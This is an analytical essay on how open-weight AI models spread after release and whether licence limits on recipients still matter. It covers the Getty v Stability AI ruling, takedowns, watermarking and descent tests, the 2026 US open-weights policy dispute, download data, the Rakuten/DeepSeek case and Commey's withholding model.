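English courts have considered the status of model weights in a copyright case against a developer. Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, but still claimed that Stability AI had imported infringing copies into the country by releasing the weights there.

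In the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that weights, though intangible, could count as an "article", the word British copyright law uses for things that people import and distribute. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also found that Stability AI's offer of the weights for download, followed by downloads in the United Kingdom, amounted to importation.

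Getty lost because the judge ruled that Stable Diffusion's weights weren't an infringing copy. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) explains that an imported article can infringe if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this covered Stable Diffusion because Stability AI had copied Getty's photographs to train it. The judge held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, a memory chip had qualified because it held copied data for a fraction of a second. Both sides accepted that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the photographs.

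The judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Tobitt (2025) reports that she thought the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Legal 500 still referred to "the current appeal" on 23 November.

The ruling on importation could help a developer that excludes the United Kingdom. If someone in London downloads HunyuanImage from a foreign mirror, an English court following this judgment could treat the download as an import. Getty lost for a reason that wouldn't apply here, because the mirror contains an exact copy of the developer's file. But the developer would first have to show that it has copyright in the weights, a question the judge did not need to decide.

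A victory for Getty on appeal would strengthen photographers' control over weights, but not necessarily the developer's. Importing or distributing an infringing article breaks British copyright law only if the person knows, or has reason to believe, that it infringes. The operator of a British mirror who kept offering Stable Diffusion after such a ruling would find it hard to claim ignorance. Getty could then have a better claim against the operator than Stability AI would.

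The result may also be different for a model that has memorised its training material. Paul Weiss notes that the parties didn't fully develop this argument in the Getty case. Adde contrasts the judgment with a Munich court's finding that OpenAI's use of song lyrics infringed copyright. The Munich decision doesn't bind English courts.

Training abroad ended Getty's main claim, but it may not protect developers everywhere. In July 2026 an Indian court held in an interim order that Indian copyright law applied to OpenAI's training on foreign servers, because the company had accessed a news agency's material from within India. The court also made a preliminary finding that the training was lawful. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in November. The dispute concerns how OpenAI used the articles, so it doesn't settle who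 owns the resulting weights.

### Takedown requests

A developer that finds a copy of its weights on another site can ask the site to remove it, without having to go to court. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can notify a site that one of its users has posted a work without permission. A site that removes the file promptly can avoid liability for hosting it. The uploader can object, and the site may then restore the file unless the copyright owner sues.

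This procedure depends on copyright, so it has the same weakness as a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the Act offers developers limited recourse, and that the main American law against hacking does too. The second conclusion is unsurprising for mirrors, because someone who downloads from a mirror hasn't broken into the developer's computers.

A takedown request might still succeed where a lawsuit would fail. The site has little to gain from defending a stranger's upload, and the uploader may not want a dispute with a large company. The site can also remove a file under its own rules, even if no one owns the weights. But takedown requests also give a developer some power to suppress files that people may lawfully share, including versions that researchers made to study its mistakes. A developer that knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for the harm it causes,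 but while the law on weights is unsettled, it is hard to show that the developer knew the claim was false.

In the example, the developer might persuade the two sites to remove the mirror and the derivative. The Singapore company would still have its copy and could keep serving the London app.

### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer can prepare for a leak by making a different pattern of very small changes to the weights in each recipient's copy and recording who received which pattern. A large model has billions of weights, and changing some of them very slightly barely affects its answers. If a copy appears on a public site, the developer compares it with the recorded patterns to identify whose copy leaked.

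The developer needs the file to make that comparison. If it can only send requests to a hosted service, it needs a mark that appears in the model's behaviour. For example, it could train each copy to give an unusual answer to a different secret prompt. Recipient marks differ from watermarks in generated text or pictures, which usually help people recognise a model's output but don't show whose copy produced it.

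A test for a mark can fail in two ways. It may miss the mark, perhaps because someone has since retrained or compressed the model, or it may match a copy to the wrong recipient, which is worse if the developer is about to accuse someone. Tse and colleagues report that fingerprints, which link derivatives to their source, and watermarks are both harder to sustain in open weights than behind an API. They give no error rates and call the monitoring of released models "methodologically underdeveloped". An error rate is useful only if it is reported with how much the tested copies had been altered, because a test that works perfectly on unaltered copies could still fail on the Toronto derivative.

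### Testing whether one model descends from another

A developer that didn't mark its copies can still test whether a suspicious model was derived from its own. The configuration files can provide a first clue, as they did when people noticed that Rakuten AI 3.0 was built on DeepSeek V3. A shared architecture is weak evidence by itself, because developers often copy published designs.

Comparing the weights themselves gives stronger evidence that one model was derived from another. Developers normally start training from random numbers, so models trained separately end up with different weights, even if they have the same design and similar abilities. Fine-tuning usually makes small adjustments, so most of a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. A close match across many layers is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The two models could still share an ancestor, so the developer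 should check that neither was built on a third company's weights.

The Singapore company keeps the derivative on its own servers, so outsiders could compare only the two models' answers. Similar answers might mean that one model descends from the other, that both learned from the same texts, or that one learned from the other's output. Tencent's licence counts as a derivative any model trained on HunyuanImage's output to perform similarly to it, but such a model may share no weights with the original, in which case comparing weights would not reveal the connection.

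A descent test also identifies the parent model but not which copy of it was used. It could show that the London app runs on the developer's model, but not that the weights had passed through Boston. To establish that, the developer would need a recipient mark that had survived the programmer's training, or records from the people involved.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

A developer could encrypt the weights so that the laboratory receives a file it can't use without a key. When the laboratory wants to run the model, its chip sends the developer a signed statement of what hardware and software it is using. If the developer approves, it releases the key to a protected part of the chip, which decrypts the weights there so that the laboratory can't access them. The laboratory could still post the encrypted file, but people who downloaded it couldn't run the model.

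The developer would also regain some ability to withdraw access. It could require the chip to request a new key every month and refuse the next request if the laboratory broke the terms. Enforcing a country exclusion would take more evidence, because proof that a chip is genuine doesn't show where it is.

This protection ends once someone extracts a readable copy, which would run anywhere. It also depends on special hardware such as secure enclaves, which Charnock and colleagues doubted were efficient enough yet for large models.

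Recipients would lose much of what makes weights useful to them. A researcher could inspect or change the weights only if the approved software allowed it, and a company would depend on the developer's key service. The arrangement suits a bank that wants to process its records in its own building, but not a public release. If the developer gave the key to anyone who asked, it would no longer control who used the model, and if it refused some people, the release wouldn't be public.

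### Ten recipients and a million downloads

Suppose a developer gives weights to ten organisations under signed contracts, with a different pattern of marks in each copy. Four yes-or-no marks are enough, because they allow 16 patterns. If a leaked file's marks match the copy sent to organisation seven, the developer knows which contract applies and who at that organisation is responsible for the files. It can demand access records, and sue if the contract required the organisation to protect the weights.

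The match wouldn't prove that organisation seven leaked the file on purpose. An employee might have acted alone, or a thief might have broken in. But it would narrow the search to one set of machines and a limited number of people. Without marks, the developer could still question all ten organisations, but at 40 hours each, that would take 400 hours.

Suppose people download the model a million times without giving their names. Twenty yes-or-no marks would be enough to tell the copies apart, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. False matches are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly matches an innocent copy once in 10,000 comparisons, the chance of a false match among the nine innocent organisations is about 0.1%, but a million downloads would produce about 100 false matches. The developer could fix this with longer marks, as long as enough of each mark survived later changes to the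 model.

Longer identifying marks can't show who downloaded each copy. Hosting sites normally send everyone the same file, so people can check their download against the developer's published hash. Marking every download differently would give each file a different hash, and that check would fail. The developer would then have a million distinct marks but no record of who received each copy. Requiring an account to download would link each mark to a username and email address, but questioning all million account holders for 40 hours each would take 40 million hours, or about 20,000 years of full-time work for one person.

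A public release also makes violations harder to prove. If only ten organisations have the weights and all have promised to keep them private, a copy on a public site shows that something has gone wrong. After a public release, it is normal for a stranger to have a copy, so the developer would have to show that the stranger used it in a forbidden place or for a forbidden purpose. Suppose the developer traced a copy running in London to an account in Boston. If the licence allowed sharing within the United States, the account holder could have lawfully given the file to a colleague there who later took it to London, so the trace alone would not show that the account holder broke the licence.

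## Whether limits on recipients still matter after distribution

A developer can't trace a million anonymous downloads, but a limit on recipients can still have an effect if people follow it without anyone checking. Those people may not be the ones the developer was worried about. The limit's effect therefore depends on who obeys it, who ignores it and what each group could have used instead. Most of the arguments about this came up in a July 2026 dispute over American policy.

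### The July letter and Amodei's answer

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the dispute began with the launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July, after which the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Microsoft organised the industry's 24 July open letter defending them. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 signatories by 2 August. OpenAI was among the later signatories, and Anthropic did not sign.

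Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say customers can also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they concede that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that closed models can also fail or be misused where outsiders can't see it, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing and shared datasets.

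The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank in Washington, observed that the letter never mentions China. The signatories therefore defend open weights in general without addressing the restriction officials were reportedly considering, which was on American companies' use of Chinese open weights.

In a reply that Anthropic published, Amodei opposed such a ban because the people likely to misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would protect American AI companies from competition without reducing the danger. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States, which could happen without open release. He wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

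He proposed keeping advanced chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree to them. He also disputed the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

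Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small developers, and that chip controls and compulsory testing favour companies that already have computing power. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong.

### Four views of what limits achieve

Neither document discusses terms like Tencent's exclusion of Europe, but the same arguments apply to them, and people draw four different conclusions.

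Some think limits on recipients are symbolic because one lawful recipient is enough to start a chain of copies that nobody can recall. On this view, a clause excluding a country restricts only where people there may download the file. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the short-lived American rule on closed weights largely symbolic because it exempted published weights. But the paper also quotes the Commerce Department as saying that it made the exemption deliberately, having judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time.

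Licence limits probably still matter to large companies after distribution, because these companies have assets to lose and a breach could come out in a lawsuit, a customer's audit or the sale of the business. A developer that wants to stop large rivals from selling its model needs a few dozen cloud companies to comply, and it can find all of them. The licence could still serve that purpose if thousands of hobbyists ignored it.

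Critics of restrictions accept that lawful companies comply, but see this as the problem, because compliance makes nobody safer if those who comply were never dangerous. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that when one provider limits access, the main effect may be to decide who gets the capability easily. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* similarly argues that the greater present risk is the harm government restrictions would do to innovation and liberty. Amodei makes the same kind of argument against a ban on Chinese models.

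The remaining view is that only withholding the weights works. Its supporters can accept all the points about copies and conclude that a developer should keep a dangerous model on its own servers. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* stresses that users can easily strip out guardrails and that the resulting risks are permanent. Beijing seems to be moving towards this approach for its most sensitive models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe an emerging system in which developers release basic capabilities freely, officials review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive models stay in China.

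These views conflict less than they seem to, because each suits a different purpose. A clause can protect a developer's revenue even if it does nothing to stop a criminal.

### What people download

If limits on recipients were passed on with the files, a developer's terms would still reach people who got a copy from someone else. The best available evidence on how the files spread comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study submitted anonymously for peer review. It analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models on Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Hugging Face counted at most one download of each model per user per day, and the study leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, because old software keeps fetching old models automatically.

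Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, those from Chinese organisations accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American organisations for 15.8%. Models from unaffiliated users accounted for 33.8%, and those from international online groups for 23.8%. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together made up about 14% of downloads.

These figures describe where the publishers of models are based, not where the people downloading them are. They show that an American restriction on American developers would not cover most of the supply. Evaluating a geographic restriction would require knowing whether people in the EU downloaded fewer copies of models that exclude the EU, which these figures can't show.

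In the study, three groups that repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. They mostly convert models into formats that run faster or on smaller machines, which many licences allow. But people download the converted copies from the repackager's page, where the original developer's gate or location block doesn't apply, though the repackager can add its own. A compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.2 was among the ten most downloaded new models. Meta put its own copies behind a gate, but readers can't tell from the study whether this version had one.

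The researchers also paid trained annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads. In 2025, only 3.6% of downloads in this sample were for gated models, so even perfectly enforced gating would have covered only a small share of them.

Models with no documented licence accounted for 31.2% of downloads in the sample in 2025, up from 17.3% in the period to 2022. This suggests that terms get lost, but it doesn't show how often, because some of those models may never have had a licence, while others may be copies whose makers left it out. Researchers would have to trace each model to its parent and compare the terms to tell the two apart.

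Mirrors are popular too. Yolo-world-mirror accounted for 2.4% of all downloads since 2020, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive for 1.1% of recent downloads. The names suggest that both are copies of earlier models, but the study has no evidence that people used them to get around a country restriction. The researchers did not separately count mirrors of region-restricted models such as HunyuanImage 3.0. The case for calling geographic limits symbolic therefore rests much more on how easily people could evade them than on evidence that they do.

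### Rakuten AI 3.0

A model's origin can go undisclosed even when a large, well-advised company makes the derivative. Rakuten AI 3.0, announced in December 2025 (Rakuten, 2025), is derived from DeepSeek V3. Rakuten published the weights the following March under an Apache 2.0 licence. The description on its model page credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming DeepSeek.

According to Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, people took less than a day to notice the type "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file of Rakuten's model. This label suggested a shared design but did not by itself prove that Rakuten had copied the weights.

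Whether Rakuten dropped any of DeepSeek's terms depends on which version of V3 it started from. DeepSeek (2023) wrote its own licence for the original weights. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported that an updated version came out under the permissive MIT licence. If Rakuten used the update, it could publish its derivative under Apache 2.0 as long as it kept DeepSeek's copyright notice. If it used the original, it may have promised users more freedom under Apache 2.0 than DeepSeek had given it.

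The next derivative carried the same label. A user called rakuten-junliu published a version compressed to about 368 gigabytes, and its page, *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, gives the licence as "Apache 2.0, same as the base model". The base model here is Rakuten's, so a company that checked the page carefully would learn what Rakuten allowed but nothing about DeepSeek.

This one case can't show how common undeclared reuse is, and the cases that are discovered are likely those where the developer published the files.

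### Five kinds of recipient

Large companies provide the best support for the view that limits still matter after distribution, though the evidence that licences change their choices is indirect. A congressional report of November 2026 examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese weights. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that DoorDash checks model files against cryptographic hashes, permits only secure file formats and treats a model's output as untrusted. A company that checks a file's security this carefully can also check its licence. But Uren doesn't describe any of the three turning down a model because of its terms, and the companies told Congress that they choose by performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

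A small developer is more likely to break a limit by accident. It may have no lawyer and may choose a converted copy of a model because it fits on the machine it owns. If the copy's download page shows the wrong licence or none, the developer won't see the terms it is supposed to follow. The limit may become a problem only later, when the developer seeks investment or sells to a large customer that asks which model it uses. It might then have to rebuild its product.

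Researchers are easy to deter because they usually have to name the model they used, so their own papers would record any breach. Their university may also require them to follow licences. For example, a robotics researcher in Harbin asked Meta to reconsider a refusal when they could have looked for an unofficial copy. Critics of restrictions have a strong case where researchers are concerned, because the people deterred include those who would study the model's faults.

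A foreign state's security services have little reason to obey a private company's licence. In 2024 the American government warned, in NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations*, that other countries could use American models to improve their military and intelligence capabilities, perhaps substantially. A licence clause excluding those countries would not prevent this, but withholding the weights might, unless the state can steal them, train its own model or download another developer's.

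Criminals ignore licences too, so a licence that excludes their country does not hinder them. If a popular hosting site takes down a model whose refusals have been removed, a casual offender may give up, but an organised group can find a copy of the original model elsewhere and remove the refusals itself.

### Commey's model of withholding

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model around the idea that keeping an AI model private delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent.

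The model includes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who look for substitutes, and opportunistic adversaries, who act mainly when access is easy. Defenders are the many organisations that protect software and other systems. A developer chooses among keeping control of access, giving selected defenders a head start before public release, publishing the weights with safeguards, and publishing them with almost none.

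Each policy r gets a welfare score:

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b_r(t) is the flow of benefits at time t, such as privacy and competition. H_r(t) is the flow of harm, which rises with opportunistic misuse and with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight. I_r is a one-time loss, which is higher for open weights because nobody can recall them.

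Without a release, group i gets an adequate substitute at a random time. Its rate is λ_i per year, so the average wait is 1/λ_i years. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. The discounted time that a group spends with the capability is

A_i = λ_i / [ρ(λ_i + ρ)]

With ρ at 0.35, this gives about 2.09 years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders, so restricting the model has given the adversaries the advantage. The formula produces this result whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do.

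That alone doesn't make release the better policy, because release also helps opportunists and adds the one-time loss. At the baseline, a head start for selected defenders scores best, at −1.067, followed by open weights with safeguards (−1.112), controlled access (−1.459) and open weights with few restrictions (−1.955). Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of the inputs. Open weights with safeguards scored best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8%.

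These percentages aren't probabilities, since Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. They also depend on the ranges chosen. With wider ranges, safeguarded open weights and controlled access were nearly tied, coming out best in 33.4% and 32.3% of cases. The level of opportunistic misuse makes a large difference, as controlled access came out best in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range but in 38.2% in the highest. The model is more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding what a developer should do.

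It also treats hosted access and gated downloads as one policy and leaves out leaks from selected recipients. Developers lose much of their control over a gated download after the first leak, so the model probably overstates how well gating works.

Commey's analysis of safeguards suggests a way to assess licence limits. Sophisticated users can remove a safeguard, but in the baseline it still deters 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduces defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Anyone can similarly ignore a licence limit. If the limit deters almost no misuse and still slows down lawful users, it has the drawback of a safeguard without the benefit. This seems to be true of country exclusions intended for security, because they sort people by location and willingness to obey, neither of which is a good guide to what they intend to do.

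### A half-year lag

How long withholding a model's weights delays people depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Commey cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. ORF Middle East reports an American government estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3 may have narrowed the gap further. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that it scored 57 in July on a widely used index of AI tests, three points below the best closed model.

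Suppose a developer has a model that matches the best closed models at finding software flaws, and other developers' open models trail it by 5.5 months, the middle of the British estimate. The developer could withhold the weights from everyone or publish them under a licence that excludes Country A. Three parties in Country A want the model, and each needs a different kind of preparation, with times invented for this example. A state agency needs half a month to start using new weights. A hospital needs 6.5 months to find a version that fits its hardware, get approval and train its staff. A criminal with little skill also needs 6.5 months, mostly to wait for someone else to publish a small version without refusals.

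| Recipient in Country A | Weights withheld from everyone | Weights published, Country A excluded by licence |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | 6 months | Half a month |
| Criminal with little skill | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| Hospital that obeys the licence | 12 months | 12 months |

Withholding the weights delays all three users by 5.5 months. Excluding them in the licence delays only the hospital, which waits for a rival model with acceptable terms, because the other two use a copy they have no right to.

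Commey's formulas can be used to estimate what a public release would add, based on how long withholding delays each group. If group i waits 1/λ_i years on average for a substitute, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λ_i t). For the state agency, λ is 2 per year, so the chance after one year is e^(−2), or about 14%. For the hospital and the criminal, λ is 1 per year, so the chance is about 37%. If the model is equally useful to all three, releasing it at the start would add the same amount to the hospital's and the criminal's expected capability at the end of the year, and more than two and a half times as much to each as to the agency's. Whether release is worthwhile then depends on how many hospitals and criminals there are and how much good or harm each can do.

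The agency's figure depends on the lag estimate. It would fall to about 7% with a four-month lag and rise to about 24% with an eight-month lag. The formula also assumes that a substitute could arrive at any time. If a substitute arrived after exactly six months, withholding would leave the agency without one until then and make no difference afterwards.

The developer could also give selected defenders a head start of length τ. If they deploy their protection at rate μ, the chance that a given defender finishes before both the adversary's substitute and the public release is

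[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)]

If deployment takes just under five months on average (Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5) and the agency finds substitutes at a rate of 2 per year, a six-month head start succeeds about half the time. Extending the head start indefinitely raises the chance only to 56%, because the agency may still find a substitute first. Faster deployment would help more than a longer head start.

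Commey warns against treating the lag between releases as the time a particular group needs to get a substitute. A comparable open model may exist for months before a small hospital has the hardware to run it. A state might get a comparable model before the lag has passed, by theft or distillation. Either case would make the gap between the agency and the hospital larger than in this example.

The calculation also covers one fixed level of ability. If a developer excluded Country A from every new release, law-abiding organisations there would stay about half a year behind for as long as the exclusion and the lag lasted.

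### What exclusion costs the excluded

Half a year may matter little to a company that uses a model to sort invoices but a great deal to a security team facing attackers with newer tools. An excluded organisation can also use hosted access, but then the provider holds its records and can cut off its access. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes an American judge's order that OpenAI hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers.

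American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies buy hosted access, according to the congressional report that Uren describes. The report doesn't include the cost of running open weights on a company's own machines, so companies that hold the weights could save more or less than this.

Governments are concerned with whether they can keep national projects going. In October 2026, after China proposed controls on exporting model weights, CNAS (2026) published Vivek Chilukuri's essay *A Closing Door on Open Weights? Implications for AI Sovereignty*. "Sovereignty" here means a country's ability to run and develop AI without another country's permission. Chilukuri interprets the draft controls as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open weights, with consequences for governments and companies abroad.

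An index he helped to compile gives an idea of how many governments would be affected. It covers 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by another of the index's compilers, examines the 40 national model projects that disclose how they build their models. Nineteen start from an open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and four do both. More than half therefore rely at least partly on weights that someone else chose to publish, though not all of those weights are Chinese, as some projects build on Llama and Mistral models.

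A country that already has a model's weights keeps them. Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely* argues that a Chinese model on Indian hardware may leave India more independent than an American model used through an interface, because the Chinese developer cannot revoke access. If Washington cut off a hosted model, every workflow built on it would break, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. ORF Middle East notes that financial institutions in other countries cannot compel an American company to give them access.

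A saved copy of an open model becomes outdated. If a national project starts from an open model that is six months behind the best closed one, and no developer publishes a better open model for a year, the project will then be about 18 months behind, apart from any improvements it makes itself. It would fall less far behind if Mistral, Meta or Amazon released a better open model during that year.

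China's draft controls would not do this in their present form, because the Commerce Ministry has promised automatic licences for open releases. But the controls would cover more models over time. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion weights, well above the proposed threshold of two trillion. If officials later made licences harder to get, they would withhold the models that other countries most wanted.

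Free weights can also create dependence. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies built telephone networks abroad. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network. A model file is easier to replace than a telephone network, but adopters build up staff, software and fine-tuned derivatives around it. The Centre for Future Generations similarly warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese weights uncritically.

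Limits can also hurt the country that imposes them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a report that Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, which suggests that users can switch models quickly. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and the figure reflects price and quality as well as access. Still, users in an excluded country are more likely to have an alternative today than they were in 2024.

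### Observations that would settle the disagreements

People disagree about whether limits on recipients bind companies or are only symbolic, and researchers could test this. Tencent restricted the preview of Hy3 in April 2026, then released the finished model without a country exclusion in July. If limits bind, use by European companies should have risen much more sharply after July than use by American ones. Comparing the two regions would account for the finished model being better everywhere. Hugging Face could estimate downloaders' countries from their IP addresses, but a researcher would also need to know which downloads came from companies.

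Researchers could test whether licence terms survive copying by taking a random sample of derivatives, identifying each one's parent by comparing weights, and checking whether the derivative's page repeats the parent's restrictions. They could also search for mirrors of HunyuanImage 3.0 by looking for files with the same hash. If the terms were rarely lost, that would undermine the claim that limits vanish as copies spread, at least for people who read licences.

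The claim that limits mainly burden lawful users depends on what people do after they are refused or excluded. A survey of rejected applicants could show how many gave up, chose another model or found a copy elsewhere. Lawful applicants would answer more honestly than criminals, so investigators would also need to record which models offenders used and how they got them. If casual offenders often used hosted services because they couldn't easily get weights, limits on distribution would look more useful than critics claim.

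The case for withholding weights depends on when a particular group first uses an equivalent model. Commey proposes recording when a developer announces a model, offers hosted access and publishes the weights, and when different groups start using it. If hostile states regularly had an equivalent within weeks, withholding would slow defenders down and give little protection against those states. The case would be much stronger if the delay were a year or more and defenders used that time to fix their systems.

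Amodei and the letter's signatories disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wants tests before release to answer this, but tests can only show what a model can do, not how quickly thousands of organisations will repair their software once they have it. For cyberattacks, that information may come from Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced in July 2026 to pass flaws found with AI to the organisations that need to fix them. Commey reports that it has begun receiving and ranking flaws but has published no figures on how long repairs take. For biology, nobody could safely release a model and wait to measure the response, so decisions will have to rest on tests of what the model can do and estimates of how fast a vaccine could follow.
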